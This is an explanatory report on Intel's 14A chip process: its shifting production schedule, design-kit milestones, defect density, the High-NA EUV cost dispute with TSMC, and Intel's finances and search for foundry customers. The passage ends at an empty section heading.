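# Intel 14A: High-NA EUV, the search for customers and US chipmaking

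## What Intel 14A is and how its schedule has moved

Intel 14A is the chip manufacturing process that Intel is developing, as of December 2026, to follow 18A, its newest process in volume production. In July, Intel's chief executive and chief financial officer told investors that early production of the company's own chips would begin in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028 (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner*). Outside companies have had a nearly final set of design files since October, but Intel identified no new outside customer that will use 14A in high volume when it reported its results that month (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*).

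### Nodes, foundries and names

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. It includes the steps a factory uses to build transistors and wiring on a silicon wafer, and the limits those steps place on a chip's design. A new node should let designers fit more transistors into the same area and run them faster or on less power.

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest, does nothing else. Intel spent most of its history making its own designs, and its manufacturing arm, Intel Foundry, still mostly does. Of the $5.8 billion in revenue that Tan and Zinsner reported for Intel Foundry in the second quarter of 2026, $293 million, about 5%, came from external customers. The rest was Intel's product groups paying Intel's factories. A date for 14A could therefore refer to Intel's own chips or to those of external customers, and the dates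 given have not all referred to the same group.

The "A" stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so 14A reads as 1.4 nanometres and 18A as 1.8, but nothing on the chip is that size. Node names once corresponded roughly to a length on the transistor, but they stopped doing so decades ago, and on current processes even the most tightly packed wires repeat at intervals of tens of nanometres. The label shows little more than that 14A comes after 18A. It can mislead even people who know the field. *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (Killian, 2026) calls 14A a "sub-nanometer node", although the label itself implies 1.4 nanometres. Names are also not comparable between companies, although Intel's 14A and TSMC's A14 happen to be close. *Intel confirms high-NA EUV deployment for 14A node* (van Gerven, 2025) describes the two as roughly equivalent and both due in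 volume in 2028.

### From design kit to volume production

A process design kit, or PDK, contains the rules, models and files that chip designers need to design for a particular node. The rules set limits, such as how close together two wires may run. The models predict how a transistor of a given shape will behave, and the files put the rules and models into a form that design software can use. The software must also work with the process. Siemens, one of the main suppliers of this software, had its tools certified for 14A in July 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens' IC design solutions now certified for Intel 14A and Intel 18A-P*.

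A PDK matures along with the factory process, and its version number shows how complete it is. With version 0.5, a company can evaluate the node and lay out test circuits, but the rules may still change and force it to redo the work. Version 0.9 should be stable enough for a commercial design. Killian reports that Intel checked the rules and models in 14A's version 0.9 against real test chips, whereas earlier work could rely on simulation. Tan called this version the "holy grail" and, according to Wccftech, planned to give it to Intel's own designers before outside customers received it in October. *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that Zinsner told a UBS conference in early December that version 1.0, the final one, would follow soon.

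Once a design is complete, the factory makes the masks that carry its pattern and starts running wafers. Risk production is early manufacturing before the process has fully qualified, and whoever orders the wafers accepts that many of the chips may not work. High-volume manufacturing, the production of sellable chips at commercial scale, comes next. Tan announced in April 2025 that 18A, the most recent example, was in risk production (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Foundry Roadmap Update*, 2025), and it entered high-volume manufacturing in the fourth quarter of that year (van Gerven, *Intel exudes optimism about 14A node*, 2026). A similar gap would take 14A from risk production in late 2027 to high-volume manufacturing in 2028, which is consistent with Intel's official dates.

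A process is also still immature when volume production starts, and its early chips are expensive to make. By July 2026, two to three quarters into volume production on 18A, Intel had cut the cost of the main version of Panther Lake, the node's first laptop processor, by roughly half since January. Zinsner expected a further 20% reduction by the end of the year.

### What changes from 18A

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. From 2011 until 18A, Intel built the channel as an upright fin with the gate on three sides, a design called FinFET. In 18A it moved to a gate-all-around design it calls RibbonFET, in which the channel is a stack of flat ribbons and the gate surrounds each one. According to Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced process and packaging technologies* (2025), the tighter control this gives the gate lets the transistor work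 at a lower voltage and leak less current when it is off. 14A will use a second generation of this design, RibbonFET 2.

The other large change in 18A was PowerVia, which moves the power wires to the back of the wafer. On most chips, power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors and compete for room. Power wires on the back can be thicker, so less voltage is lost on the way to the transistors, and the front has more space for signals. Intel says PowerVia improves use of the area available for logic by up to 10% and performance at constant power by up to 4%. Intel 14A replaces PowerVia with a new version, PowerDirect, which Intel (2025) describes as "direct contact power delivery". PowerVia brings current up through a vertical connection beside the transistor and into it from above, while PowerDirect brings it in from underneath, which shortens the path and saves the space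 the connection took up.

14A also gives designers a new way to trade speed against area. They assemble most of a chip from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a small logical function. *Intel details 14A performance and new 'Turbo Cells'*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that 14A offers these in three heights: tall cells for the highest frequencies, medium ones for performance per watt, and short ones for density. Processors use the short cells heavily, but these drive their signals weakly, and a processor's slowest chain of logic limits its clock speed. Turbo Cells are double-height cells that drive signals more strongly. Designers can place them along only the slowest chains and keep the rest of the block dense and economical.

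Intel first put 14A on its public roadmap in February 2024, when it promised a new node every two years with variants in between. It has named one variant, 14A-E, which adds enhancements for power efficiency. 14A's other distinguishing feature is its use of High-NA lithography scanners, which changes how the factory prints the patterns. Van Gerven (2025) reported that customers would be able to have the same designs printed with the older scanners.

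Intel's stated targets for 14A, measured against 18A, are:

- 15–20% more performance per watt, at the same power;
- or 25–35% less power, at the same performance;
- 1.3 times the chip density.

The first two figures are alternatives. A chip that draws 100 watts on 18A could run 15–20% faster on 14A at the same power, or at its old speed on 65–75 watts, and a designer may choose something in between. At 1.3 times the density, the same circuit should fit in about 77% of the area. All three figures come from an internal Intel analysis of April 2025, more than two years before planned risk production, and Intel gives the usual warning that they may change. The gains are about the same size as those Intel gives for 18A over its predecessor, Intel 3, which are more than 15% in performance per watt and 1.3 times the density.

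Intel has raised its targets for 14A since first announcing them. At a conference in 2024, Ann Kelleher, then head of Intel's process development, gave targets of over 15% better performance per watt and 20% higher density, with 14A-E adding another 5% in performance, according to Wccftech's *Intel's Next-Gen 14A Process Node Delivers 15% Higher Performance Per Watt*. The dates given with those targets were also earlier than the current ones.

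### The dates

Most of the statements in the table below come from Intel's own remarks or from reports of its events. In July 2025 Intel warned that it might drop 14A if it could not find a large outside customer, and the timing was vague for the first months afterward. *Intel at Goldman Sachs Conference*, a summary from later that year, mentions only "hard design choices" by 2027. In its *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intel said when it expected customers to commit to designs but gave no date for manufacturing them. The 2029 target for mass production comes from Joo (2026), *Intel Accelerates 1.4nm Foundry Push, Targets Mass Production in 2029*, which reports on Tan's talk at a J.P. Morgan conference on 19 May.

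| Date of statement | What it promised | Whose chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 and soon after | 14A ready for production by 2026, 14A-E by 2027 | No distinction | Wccftech |
| April 2025 | Risk production in 2027, high volume in 2028 | No distinction | van Gerven |
| Later in 2025 | Hard design choices by 2027 | Not stated | *Intel at Goldman Sachs Conference* |
| January 2026 | Production-ready in 2027 | Investment sized for Intel's own products | van Gerven |
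| April 2026 | Early design commitments from the second half of 2026 into the first half of 2027 | Outside customers | Intel |
| May 2026 | Mass production in 2029; PDK 0.9 in October | PDK for outside customers; production to follow talks with them | Joo |
| July 2026 | PDK 0.5 complete; risk production in the second half of 2027, high volume in 2028 | Risk production for Intel's products; volume not assigned to either | Tan and Zinsner |
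| October 2026 | PDK 0.9 released | Outside customers; Intel's designers due to have it earlier | Blackwood, Wccftech |
| December 2026 | PDK 1.0 soon; risk production in 2027 | PDK for all designers; risk production for Intel's products | 快科技 |

"Ready for production" is a looser phrase than "risk production", but on any reading of the first two rows, 14A slipped by about a year between early 2024 and April 2025. The main dates have not moved since. From July 2025 to July 2026, Intel left open whether it would go ahead with 14A at all. Its July 2026 commitment restored the April 2025 schedule, adding only the words "for our internal products" after "risk production".

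That addition probably accounts for 2029 as well. Joo presented the year as part of an acceleration and said mass production would follow discussions with customers about volumes and designs. A customer that commits to 14A in the first half of 2027 still has to complete a large design, have masks made and take its own chips through risk production, so volume production in 2029 would not be surprising. The 2028 date seems to be based mainly on Intel's needs. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes it to demand for the company's own processors. The most likely reading is therefore that volume production starts in 2028 for Intel and about 2029 for anyone else. This is an inference, because the prepared remarks of July give no separate volume date for outside customers and the 2029 figure comes from a press account of what Tan said.

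### Defects and yield

Whether 14A keeps to these dates depends a good deal on its defect density, the number of flaws per unit of wafer area that are serious enough to stop a chip from working. Defect density largely determines yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

Intel has been unusually positive about 14A's progress. In July 2026 Tan said that its defect density and transistor performance were "all outpacing 18A development", meaning they were better than 18A's had been at the same stage. In August CFO Zinsner said that defects were falling faster than Intel had expected and that "we have not seen this performance since 22nm", according to Tom's Hardware in *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Schilling, in *Fertigung in Intel 14A*, likewise reported the best start since 22 nm. By December Zinsner was also citing good yields on SRAM, the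 dense on-chip memory that manufacturers commonly use to test a new process.

The 22 nm process dates from 2011. The next two nodes, 14 nm and 10 nm, both reached volume late because too few of the chips worked, and Intel lost its lead over TSMC because of the second delay, which lasted years. Being ahead of every Intel node since 22 nm is good news, but some of those nodes did poorly. Intel has also offered only comparisons. Neither the July remarks nor 快科技's account of the December ones gives a figure for 14A in defects per square centimetre that an outsider could compare with TSMC's processes.

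A simple formula shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose that flaws land on the wafer at random, independently of one another, and that a single one kills a chip. With D flaws per square centimetre, a chip of A square centimetres catches A × D of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is

Y = exp(−A × D).

The values below are illustrations and not Intel's numbers.

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
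|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 67% | about 4% |
| 0.1 | about 90% | about 45% |

The small chip is commercially viable in either row, but the large one, about the size of the biggest AI processors, is not viable in the first. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 88 of the large chips, of which three or four would work at 0.4 defects per square centimetre and about 40 at 0.1. The wafer costs the same to process in both cases, so at the lower defect density each working large chip costs about one-eleventh as much, while each working small chip costs about a quarter less. Real factories do somewhat better than the formula on large chips, because flaws tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits to replace broken ones, but the gap between small and large chips remains.

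The same defect density therefore matters more to some users of 14A than to others. Intel increasingly builds its processors from several small dies, or tiles, which it can test individually before joining them in a package. It said in April 2026 that it had moved more of its future tiles to 14A. Processors made from tiles can go on sale while the defect density is still fairly high. A customer with a single very large die would need a much lower defect density, and would want to see the figure before signing. More evidence should come once Intel starts risk production. John Pitzer, its head of investor relations, said in December that the company would report on progress when it had wafers out of the factory and measurements from them.

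## Whether High-NA EUV gives 14A an advantage

High-NA scanners should make a few of 14A's layers cheaper and quicker to print, but they probably add little to what a 14A chip can do. Intel can also print those layers with older low-NA scanners, under compatible design rules. TSMC will not use High-NA on A14, the closest rival node. Intel and TSMC disagree mainly about cost, which depends on how many low-NA exposures one High-NA exposure replaces.

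### How a higher NA prints finer lines

A scanner copies a pattern from a mask onto a wafer coated with resist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it. In an EUV scanner, the light comes from a tin plasma and has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass absorbs this light, so the scanner directs it with mirrors. The mask is also a mirror, with the pattern formed in a material that absorbs the light. After exposure, the factory develops the resist and etches the pattern into the material underneath.

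Fine patterns scatter light at wide angles, and any light that misses the optics takes detail with it. The numerical aperture, or NA, is the sine of the half-angle of the cone of light that reaches the wafer. That angle is about 19° at an NA of 0.33 and 33° at 0.55. Middleton (2024), in *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*, calls wavelength and NA the two main "knobs" for printing smaller features. The formula is

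R = k₁ × λ / NA,

where R is half the distance at which the finest printable lines repeat, λ is the wavelength, and k₁ stands for how hard the factory pushes everything else, such as the illumination and the resist. For a single exposure k₁ cannot go below 0.25. At k₁ = 0.3 the results are:

- low-NA: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 = about 12.3 nm;
- High-NA: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.55 = about 7.4 nm.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes these scanners, rates the resolution of the two types at 13 nm and 8 nm, which corresponds to a slightly easier k₁. Imec's *High-NA EUVL* explains that a resolution of 8 nm means lines that repeat every 16 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, the product page for the current High-NA model, advertises features 1.7 times smaller in a single exposure and transistor densities 2.9 times higher. The density figure is the square of the first number and describes what the optics could print.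 Intel's density target for 14A is only 1.3 times that of 18A.

High-NA competes with multi-patterning, a method that already works and lets low-NA scanners also produce lines finer than 13 nm. In multi-patterning, the factory divides one layer's pattern among several exposures, each coarse enough to print, with extra deposition and etching in between.

High-NA also reduces the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus falls with the square of the NA, so at 0.55 it is only about 36% of what it is at 0.33. The resist has to be thinner than that range. Chen, in *High-NA Hard Sell*, puts the depth of focus below 30 nm and argues that so thin a film absorbs too little light, so random variation in where the photons land distorts the printed edges. Patel and Koch (2025), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, are less worried. In *High-NA is Here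 (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, they expect metal-oxide resists, which survive etching even as very thin films, to replace the usual organic ones. They also report that Intel's High-NA scanners held focus better than its low-NA ones.

### Half the field

A wider cone of light at the wafer would normally mean a wider cone at the mask too, and the incoming and reflected beams there would start to overlap. Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, avoided this by shrinking the mask pattern by a factor of eight in one direction and the usual four in the other. Heil (2015) set out the geometry for Zeiss. A mask pattern of 104 × 132 mm now gives a field of 26 × 16.5 mm on the wafer, half the 26 × 33 mm it would give if shrunk by four in both directions.

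The largest chip that fits in one exposure therefore falls from 858 mm² to 429 mm². Intel's tile-based processors fit easily, but an 800 mm² AI processor does not. Its designers can divide it into smaller dies, or the factory can stitch it. Stitching means printing the two halves of each High-NA layer in separate exposures and joining them along a seam. The halves usually differ, so each stitched layer needs two masks, and wires that cross the seam must line up to within about a nanometre. Intel measured an alignment error of 0.6 nm between High-NA and low-NA scanners, according to Patel and Koch, and Intel and ASML declared that stitching carried no penalty. Patel and Koch still expect at least some restrictions on what designers may place near the seam, and they call it an open question whether chip companies will accept a stitched die.

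A bigger mask would remove the seam. Masks have been six inches square since the 1980s, and a 6 × 12 inch mask would restore the full 26 × 33 mm field. But the machines that make, coat, write, clean and carry masks would all have to change. Intel has argued for the larger format for more than three years, and in September 2026 TSMC and ASML launched a joint initiative to develop it (TSMC, 2026). They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and scanners ready for advanced production by 2033. Even if they meet those dates, 14A will use half-size fields for its first five years of volume production.

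The scanner is also expensive, at around $400 million, twice the price of a standard EUV machine, according to a news report that Euronext carried in July 2026. Throughput was a weakness at first, partly because the exposure field is half the standard size, so covering a wafer takes twice as many exposures. ASML compensated with faster stages. The first model, the EXE:5000, processes 110 wafers an hour and the EXE:5200B processes 175, according to Malik's *The Future Of EUV*. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* that ASML shipped the first EXE:5200B in July 2025, almost certainly to Intel.

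### Intel's case

At Intel's foundry event in April 2025, a company representative said High-NA EUV was "lower cost", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node* (2025). The example was a dense layer of metal wiring, which takes three exposures and about 40 process steps with low-NA scanners. One exposure prints coarse lines, which deposition and etching split into lines at the final spacing. The other two cut the lines to length and add the wider wires. A High-NA scanner prints the whole pattern in one exposure.

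Sources differ on how many of the 40 steps High-NA EUV eliminates. Nenni writes in a forum post, *Intel Installs ASML TWINSCAN EXE:5200B High-NA EUV System for 14A Process Node*, that some layers go from 40 steps to fewer than 10. IBM found that the low-NA sequence has roughly twice as many steps as the High-NA one, which would leave about 20. The two counts may cover different layers. Either way, the wafer spends less time in the factory and goes through fewer operations that can damage it.

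The Belgian research institute imec argues that High-NA images have more contrast, so the resist needs less light and can be exposed faster. Its *High NA EUV lithography* reports a gain of about 60% in the required dose for holes and pillars spaced 29 nm apart. However, Patel and Koch report IBM's finding that a single High-NA exposure may leave too large a gap between the ends of neighbouring wires. Low-NA multi-patterning keeps this gap small by using a separate mask to cut the lines. High-NA might need an extra etching tool to match it, which would reduce the saving.

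Intel also values the head start. It installed the first commercial High-NA scanner in Oregon in 2024, and Futurum argues in *Will Intel Foundry's High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* (2026) that rivals can buy the machine but not the experience of running it in volume. Futurum, an analyst firm that does business with many technology companies, probably overstates Intel's lead, which is in production. It dates TSMC's installation of its first evaluation tools to early 2026, but van Gerven had already listed TSMC and Samsung among the owners of High-NA research scanners in July 2025.

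That lead is real, and it began on 18A. In July 2026 ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA in high-volume manufacturing for some of its Panther Lake laptop processors. Intel had qualified certain 18A layers on both types of scanner in Oregon, and the yields matched. So 14A is no longer the first node to use High-NA in volume production, although it was the first that Intel designed around it. (Intel had once planned to use High-NA on 18A from the start, but later said that the node was developing too fast to wait for the machines.)

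In September, ASML (2026) and Intel reported a total of more than one million wafers processed to date. The total includes early tool certification and testing, research and development, and volume production on select layers for a subset of Panther Lake processors, so it is not a count of wafers sold. The companies did not break it down by use. A single EXE:5200B running non-stop at its rated speed would process a million wafers in about eight months, but the total is still far above the 30,000 wafers that Intel had exposed by early 2025.

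The companies also said that alignment, throughput and availability were meeting Intel's expectations. This is good evidence that the scanner is reliable enough for a factory. It is weaker evidence about 14A, since Intel can print the same 18A layers with low-NA scanners and 14A's tightest layers will put greater demands on the optics. Matching yields also don't settle the question of cost.

### TSMC and the case for waiting

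TSMC says it has kept High-NA out of mass production because of cost, and it has never claimed that the technology does not work. In *TSMC skips high-NA for A14* (van Gerven, 2025), Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, explained that the company could move from its 2 nm node to A14 without High-NA and keep the number of processing steps about the same. Each new generation adds masks, and TSMC tries to limit the increase because masks and exposures cost money. Zhang's test for adopting the new scanners was "meaningful, measurable benefit", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology*. In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company had already bought High-NA tools for research and that cost was the only obstacle to using them in mass production, according to TrendForce.

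Three months later, TSMC said it intends to use High-NA in high-volume manufacturing from 2030, at first with six-inch masks. It expects the number of layers that need High-NA to rise as transistors become more complex. Van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, called this a major shift after years of TSMC playing down the technology. The change does not affect A14, or the A13 and A12 nodes planned for 2029. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* suggests A10 or A11 as the first node to use it. If both companies keep to their plans, Intel will have used High-NA on 14A for about two years before TSMC starts.

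Samsung plans to use High-NA in volume production of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, by 2028, as it announced with ASML (2026), but its foundry business is moving more slowly than Intel's. Chen (2026), in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus*, describes a debate that has become more about financial returns than yield. Van Gerven gives 2030 for Samsung without separating memory from foundry, but that date probably refers to logic chips. SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, is also aiming for DRAM production in 2028 and took delivery of a production scanner in September 2025, according to 박 and 황 (2026), in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'[종합]*.

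Memory makers have reason to adopt High-NA early. DRAM chips are small enough that the half-size field is not a problem, and they sell largely on price. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung rep says High-NA EUV is good for logic fabrication* reported that a Samsung memory specialist had earlier worried publicly about the cost of High-NA and thought chipmakers might prefer double patterning. Samsung's 2028 plan suggests that the company now finds the cost acceptable for at least some DRAM layers.

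### A worked cost example

The most quoted figure in this dispute is that a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a low-NA one. The data came from IBM, though the figure is usually attributed to SemiAnalysis. Patel and Koch took it from a talk that IBM's Luciana Meli gave at a lithography conference in February 2025. The estimate drew on simulations and on work at the High-NA laboratory in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. IBM wanted the industry to adopt High-NA at this generation, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the cost. The estimate predates the first shipment of the faster EXE:5200B, and the ratio may have changed since.

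The costs in this example are illustrative, not Intel's own. Suppose one low-NA exposure costs 1, one High-NA exposure costs 2.5, and the other processing each exposure requires, such as deposition and etching, costs p. With that processing included, one High-NA exposure costs 2.5 + p, and n low-NA exposures cost n × (1 + p).

| Other processing per exposure (p) | One High-NA exposure | Two low-NA | Three low-NA | Four low-NA |
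|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.65 | 3.15 | 3.3 | 4.95 | 6.6 |

High-NA is cheaper than two low-NA exposures only when the extra processing costs more than half as much as one low-NA exposure. It is cheaper than three regardless of the processing cost.

IBM's talk also gives a rough estimate of p. It put the cost of a four-mask low-NA sequence at 1.7 to 2.1 times that of a single High-NA pass, which in this simple model corresponds to a p of roughly 0.1 to 0.65. Most of that range is below 0.5, which fits Patel and Koch's conclusion that low-NA is cheaper where two exposures are enough, but the top of the range is above 0.5. For double patterning, the two methods are close enough in cost that a better scanner or a cheaper etch could change which one is cheaper.

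ASML and Intel object that this kind of analysis ignores the value of a simpler process (van Gerven, 2025, *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis*). The objection has some force, because the term p covers the cost of the added steps but not the chips they spoil or the extra time before a wafer is ready to sell. Counting these would favour High-NA, but neither company has published figures for them.

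Patel and Koch find that High-NA saves money on only a few of 14A's roughly 100 layers, the metal layers where it replaces three exposures. At a p of 0.5, each of these layers would save the equivalent of one and a half low-NA exposures, which is worthwhile but would not greatly reduce the cost of a wafer. They also point out that TSMC may not use three exposures on any layer of A14. If it needs no more than two, Intel is right to use High-NA in 2028 and TSMC is right to wait, because each is comparing the new scanner with its own process.

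Futurum adds that TSMC has already written off the purchase cost of many of its low-NA scanners, which makes extra exposures on them look cheap. This holds only while the scanners have spare capacity. EUV capacity is scarce now, and a scanner that prints one layer three times has less time for other wafers. Intel seems to have had capacity in mind on 18A. Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel Foundry's manufacturing, said in July that qualifying the High-NA option was giving customers "increased output" from the tools Intel already had.

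Larger masks would change this cost comparison more than any other expected development. ASML expects them to raise the scanner's productivity by up to 40%, according to 박 and 황. If the cost of an exposure fell in proportion, the figure of 2.5 would drop to about 1.8, and High-NA would cost less than even two low-NA exposures at any value of p. A more expensive scanner would offset part of the gain. The potential saving helps to explain why TSMC backed the mask initiative on the same day that it committed to High-NA. However, larger masks will arrive too late to benefit 14A in its first years.

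### The low-NA version of 14A

In April 2025 Chandrasekaran said that Intel could make 14A with either low-NA or High-NA EUV, that their design rules were compatible, and that customers would notice no difference. Intel had data from both 18A and 14A showing equal yields with the two methods. Tom's Hardware attributes the decision to keep both options to Intel's troubled 10 nm node, which relied on too many new techniques at once.

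By September 2026 van Gerven was describing High-NA on 14A as confirmed, and the results on 18A make Intel less likely to drop it. ASML was more guarded in its July announcement, which mentioned "flexibility to incorporate into future nodes based on customer needs" and did not name 14A.

If both versions print the same designs, the density and speed that Intel has promised for 14A cannot depend on High-NA, because they come from the transistors, power delivery and design rules, which the low-NA version shares. High-NA can still lower the cost of some layers, shorten production times and reduce demand on Intel's low-NA scanners. Intel has said, however, that High-NA could also allow it to thin out the metal layers and gain some performance. A design that relied on this might cost more to print with low-NA, or be impossible to print that way.

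A very large chip designed with room for a seam will probably print on either type of scanner, but an 800 mm² chip without that room needs the full field, which only low-NA scanners can provide until the larger masks arrive. In September 2026 Intel advised High-NA customers to arrange their designs to fit the half-size field or to use the stitching tools in its design kit. A company that wants to do neither would need Intel to keep the low-NA version of 14A in production.

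## Whether 14A needs an outside customer, and who might be one

Intel no longer needs an outside customer to bring 14A into production, but it probably needs one to earn a good return on the node and to afford the next. In July 2025 it said 14A might not go ahead without an outside customer. A year later it committed to the node, mainly because demand for its own processors had risen. By early December 2026 it had not announced a volume contract with an outside customer for 14A.

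### The July 2025 warning

Intel warned in a quarterly filing on 24 July 2025, its *Form 10-Q* (2025), that it "may pause or discontinue" 14A and later nodes unless it won a significant external customer and met important customer milestones. CRN's *Intel’s Earnings Bombshell* quotes the warning. Intel also admitted that it had not yet won a significant external customer for any node.

Without 14A, Intel would have kept making products on 18A and its improved version, 18A-P, and sent more advanced designs to other foundries. It might also have had to write down the value of its factories. In its annual report of January 2026, Intel said that if it stopped 14A, it would come to depend mainly on TSMC, with which it has no long-term contract. It would probably abandon its unfinished factories in Ohio, and it might have to repay government incentives. It also expected large write-downs on its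 more than $100 billion of property and equipment, most of which was for the foundry business. Intel added that a decision to stop might be "effectively irreversible", because it would lose the engineers and their knowledge.

On the day of the July filing, Tan (2025) told staff in a memo, *Steps in the Right Direction*, that Intel had invested "too much, too soon" in factories without enough demand. He said spending on 14A would now follow confirmed customer commitments, with "no more blank checks".

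Zinsner argued that Intel's own products could pay for nodes up to and including 18A, but not for 14A. Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* quotes a passage from the results call that attributes this to 14A's higher capital cost. For an acceptable return, Intel would need both its own products and "a meaningful external customer".

### A fixed-cost example

The argument depends on spreading a fixed cost over enough wafers. The figures here are invented to show how it works and are not Intel's. Suppose Intel spends a fixed sum F on developing a node and equipping a first factory, and each wafer then costs another $8,000 to process. Over the node's life Intel makes N wafers, so

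cost per wafer = F / N + $8,000.

Suppose F is $20 billion for an older node and $30 billion for a newer one, and a finished wafer from either is worth $20,000.

| Wafers over the node's life | Cost per wafer, older node | Cost per wafer, newer node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $28,000 | $38,000 |
| 2 million | $18,000 | $23,000 |
| 2.5 million | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 million | about $14,700 | $18,000 |

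If Intel's own products need 2 million wafers, the older node makes $2,000 on each wafer and the newer one loses $3,000. The newer node breaks even at 2.5 million wafers. Either an outside customer or Intel's own product groups could order the additional half million. The newer node would also break even at 2 million if each wafer were worth $23,000.

The example somewhat overstates the benefit of extra volume. Much of a node's capital cost is for tools, and a factory needs more of them to make more wafers. Extra orders spread the development cost and the cost of the smallest efficient factory over more wafers, but not the cost of every scanner.

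### The July 2026 commitment

In January 2026, Intel was still telling investors that it would not build meaningful 14A capacity until customers committed to volumes, and that it would spend mainly on development until then, according to Converge Digest's *Intel closes 2025 flat as data center and AI revenue grows*. In its annual report that month, Intel mentioned one initial product planned for 14A and kept open the option of having later ones made elsewhere.

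In July Tan announced that Intel had decided during the second quarter to "fully commit to high volume ramps in 2028". Tan and Zinsner attributed the decision to progress with external customers and increased demand for Intel's own products. They gave no customer names, numbers or volumes as evidence of the progress with external customers.

Intel's figures support the second. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports second-quarter data-centre revenue of $6.3 billion, up 59% from a year earlier. Average server prices rose 48%, mostly because customers bought more expensive models, and Intel could not make enough chips to meet demand. Zinsner expected industry-wide unit sales of server processors to grow at strong double-digit rates in 2026 and 2027, with the momentum lasting into 2028.

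This changes the premise of the 2025 argument but not its logic. In the example, Intel now expects its own product groups to need more wafers, and probably expects each wafer to be worth more. It has not published a calculation showing that 14A would earn an acceptable return on those products alone.

Two other things had probably made cancellation less attractive by then. Intel had spent another year's development money, which it could not recover by stopping. If it dropped its own leading-edge node, it would also have to find capacity at TSMC during a shortage of leading-edge wafers, memory and substrates that Tan described as one of the most severe in the industry's history.

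Intel's current shortage is weak evidence of demand for 14A, because the chips it cannot make fast enough in 2026 use older nodes, while 14A products will need buyers from 2028 onwards. Intel already expects PC sales to fall by a low double-digit percentage in 2026. It has also misjudged demand before. It took charges of $3.3 billion in 2024 and $950 million in 2025 on manufacturing assets for which it had little or no further use.

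Intel has softened the warning in its filings since 2025.

| Filing | Condition | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, July 2025 | A significant external customer, and customer milestones | Whether 14A continues |
| Annual, January 2026 | A significant external customer | Whether 14A continues |
| Quarterly, July 2026 | Committed demand from Intel's own products and external customers | How far and how fast Intel expands its factories |

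The July 2026 filing still refers investors to the risks in the annual report, but its passage on future nodes no longer mentions a pause. Its wording is also more cautious than Tan's. Intel says it has "committed to completing development" of 14A and has several of its own products designed for the node. It is also expanding its factories, by an amount that depends on committed demand.

The commitment may also help Intel find customers. The old warning gave them a reason to stay away, since few companies will design a chip for a node that its owner may cancel. Intel acknowledged in January that such doubts could also put off customers for 18A-P, because a company moving to a new foundry wants to know there will be a next node.

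### How Intel is paying for it

Intel Foundry lost about $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $2.1 billion on revenue of $5.8 billion in the second, and $1.9 billion in the third, for a total of about $6.4 billion. The losses are shrinking, and Intel's product groups more than covered the second-quarter loss with an operating profit of $4.8 billion. However, those groups are also the foundry's main customers, so the division of profit depends partly on the prices Intel charges itself.

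External revenue is a better measure of the outside business, but even it makes that business look stronger than it is. It was $293 million in the second quarter, up from $22 million a year earlier, and Intel attributes the increase mainly to Altera, a maker of programmable chips. Altera belonged to Intel until September 2025, when Intel sold 51% of it, and its orders have counted as external since then. Intel recorded $181 million of revenue from Altera in the quarter. If all of that was for foundry work, the other outside customers together paid about $110 million.

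Intel plans to spend more than $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, but only part of this is for 14A. For example, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists a €5 billion investment to expand capacity, mainly for server processors on the older Intel 3 node. At the end of June, the company had about $30 billion in cash and short-term investments and $50.5 billion of debt, after paying $14.2 billion to buy back a 49% interest in its Irish factory.

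Intel's $23 billion share sale equals roughly a year of capital spending at the 2026 rate. The money makes Intel less likely to have to stop 14A halfway for lack of cash, but it doesn't improve the return on the node, which still depends on how many wafers Intel can sell and at what price.

Nvidia and SoftBank bought Intel shares in private sales in 2025, but these investments did not make either company a 14A customer. Nvidia is also working with Intel on a custom version of Intel's Xeon server processor. That is an Intel product, whereas a 14A foundry order from Nvidia would be for a chip that Nvidia had designed. The $1.7 billion in deposits that Intel agreed with customers in early 2026 is not evidence of 14A customers either, since Intel does not link the deposits to foundry work.

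### The evidence for customers

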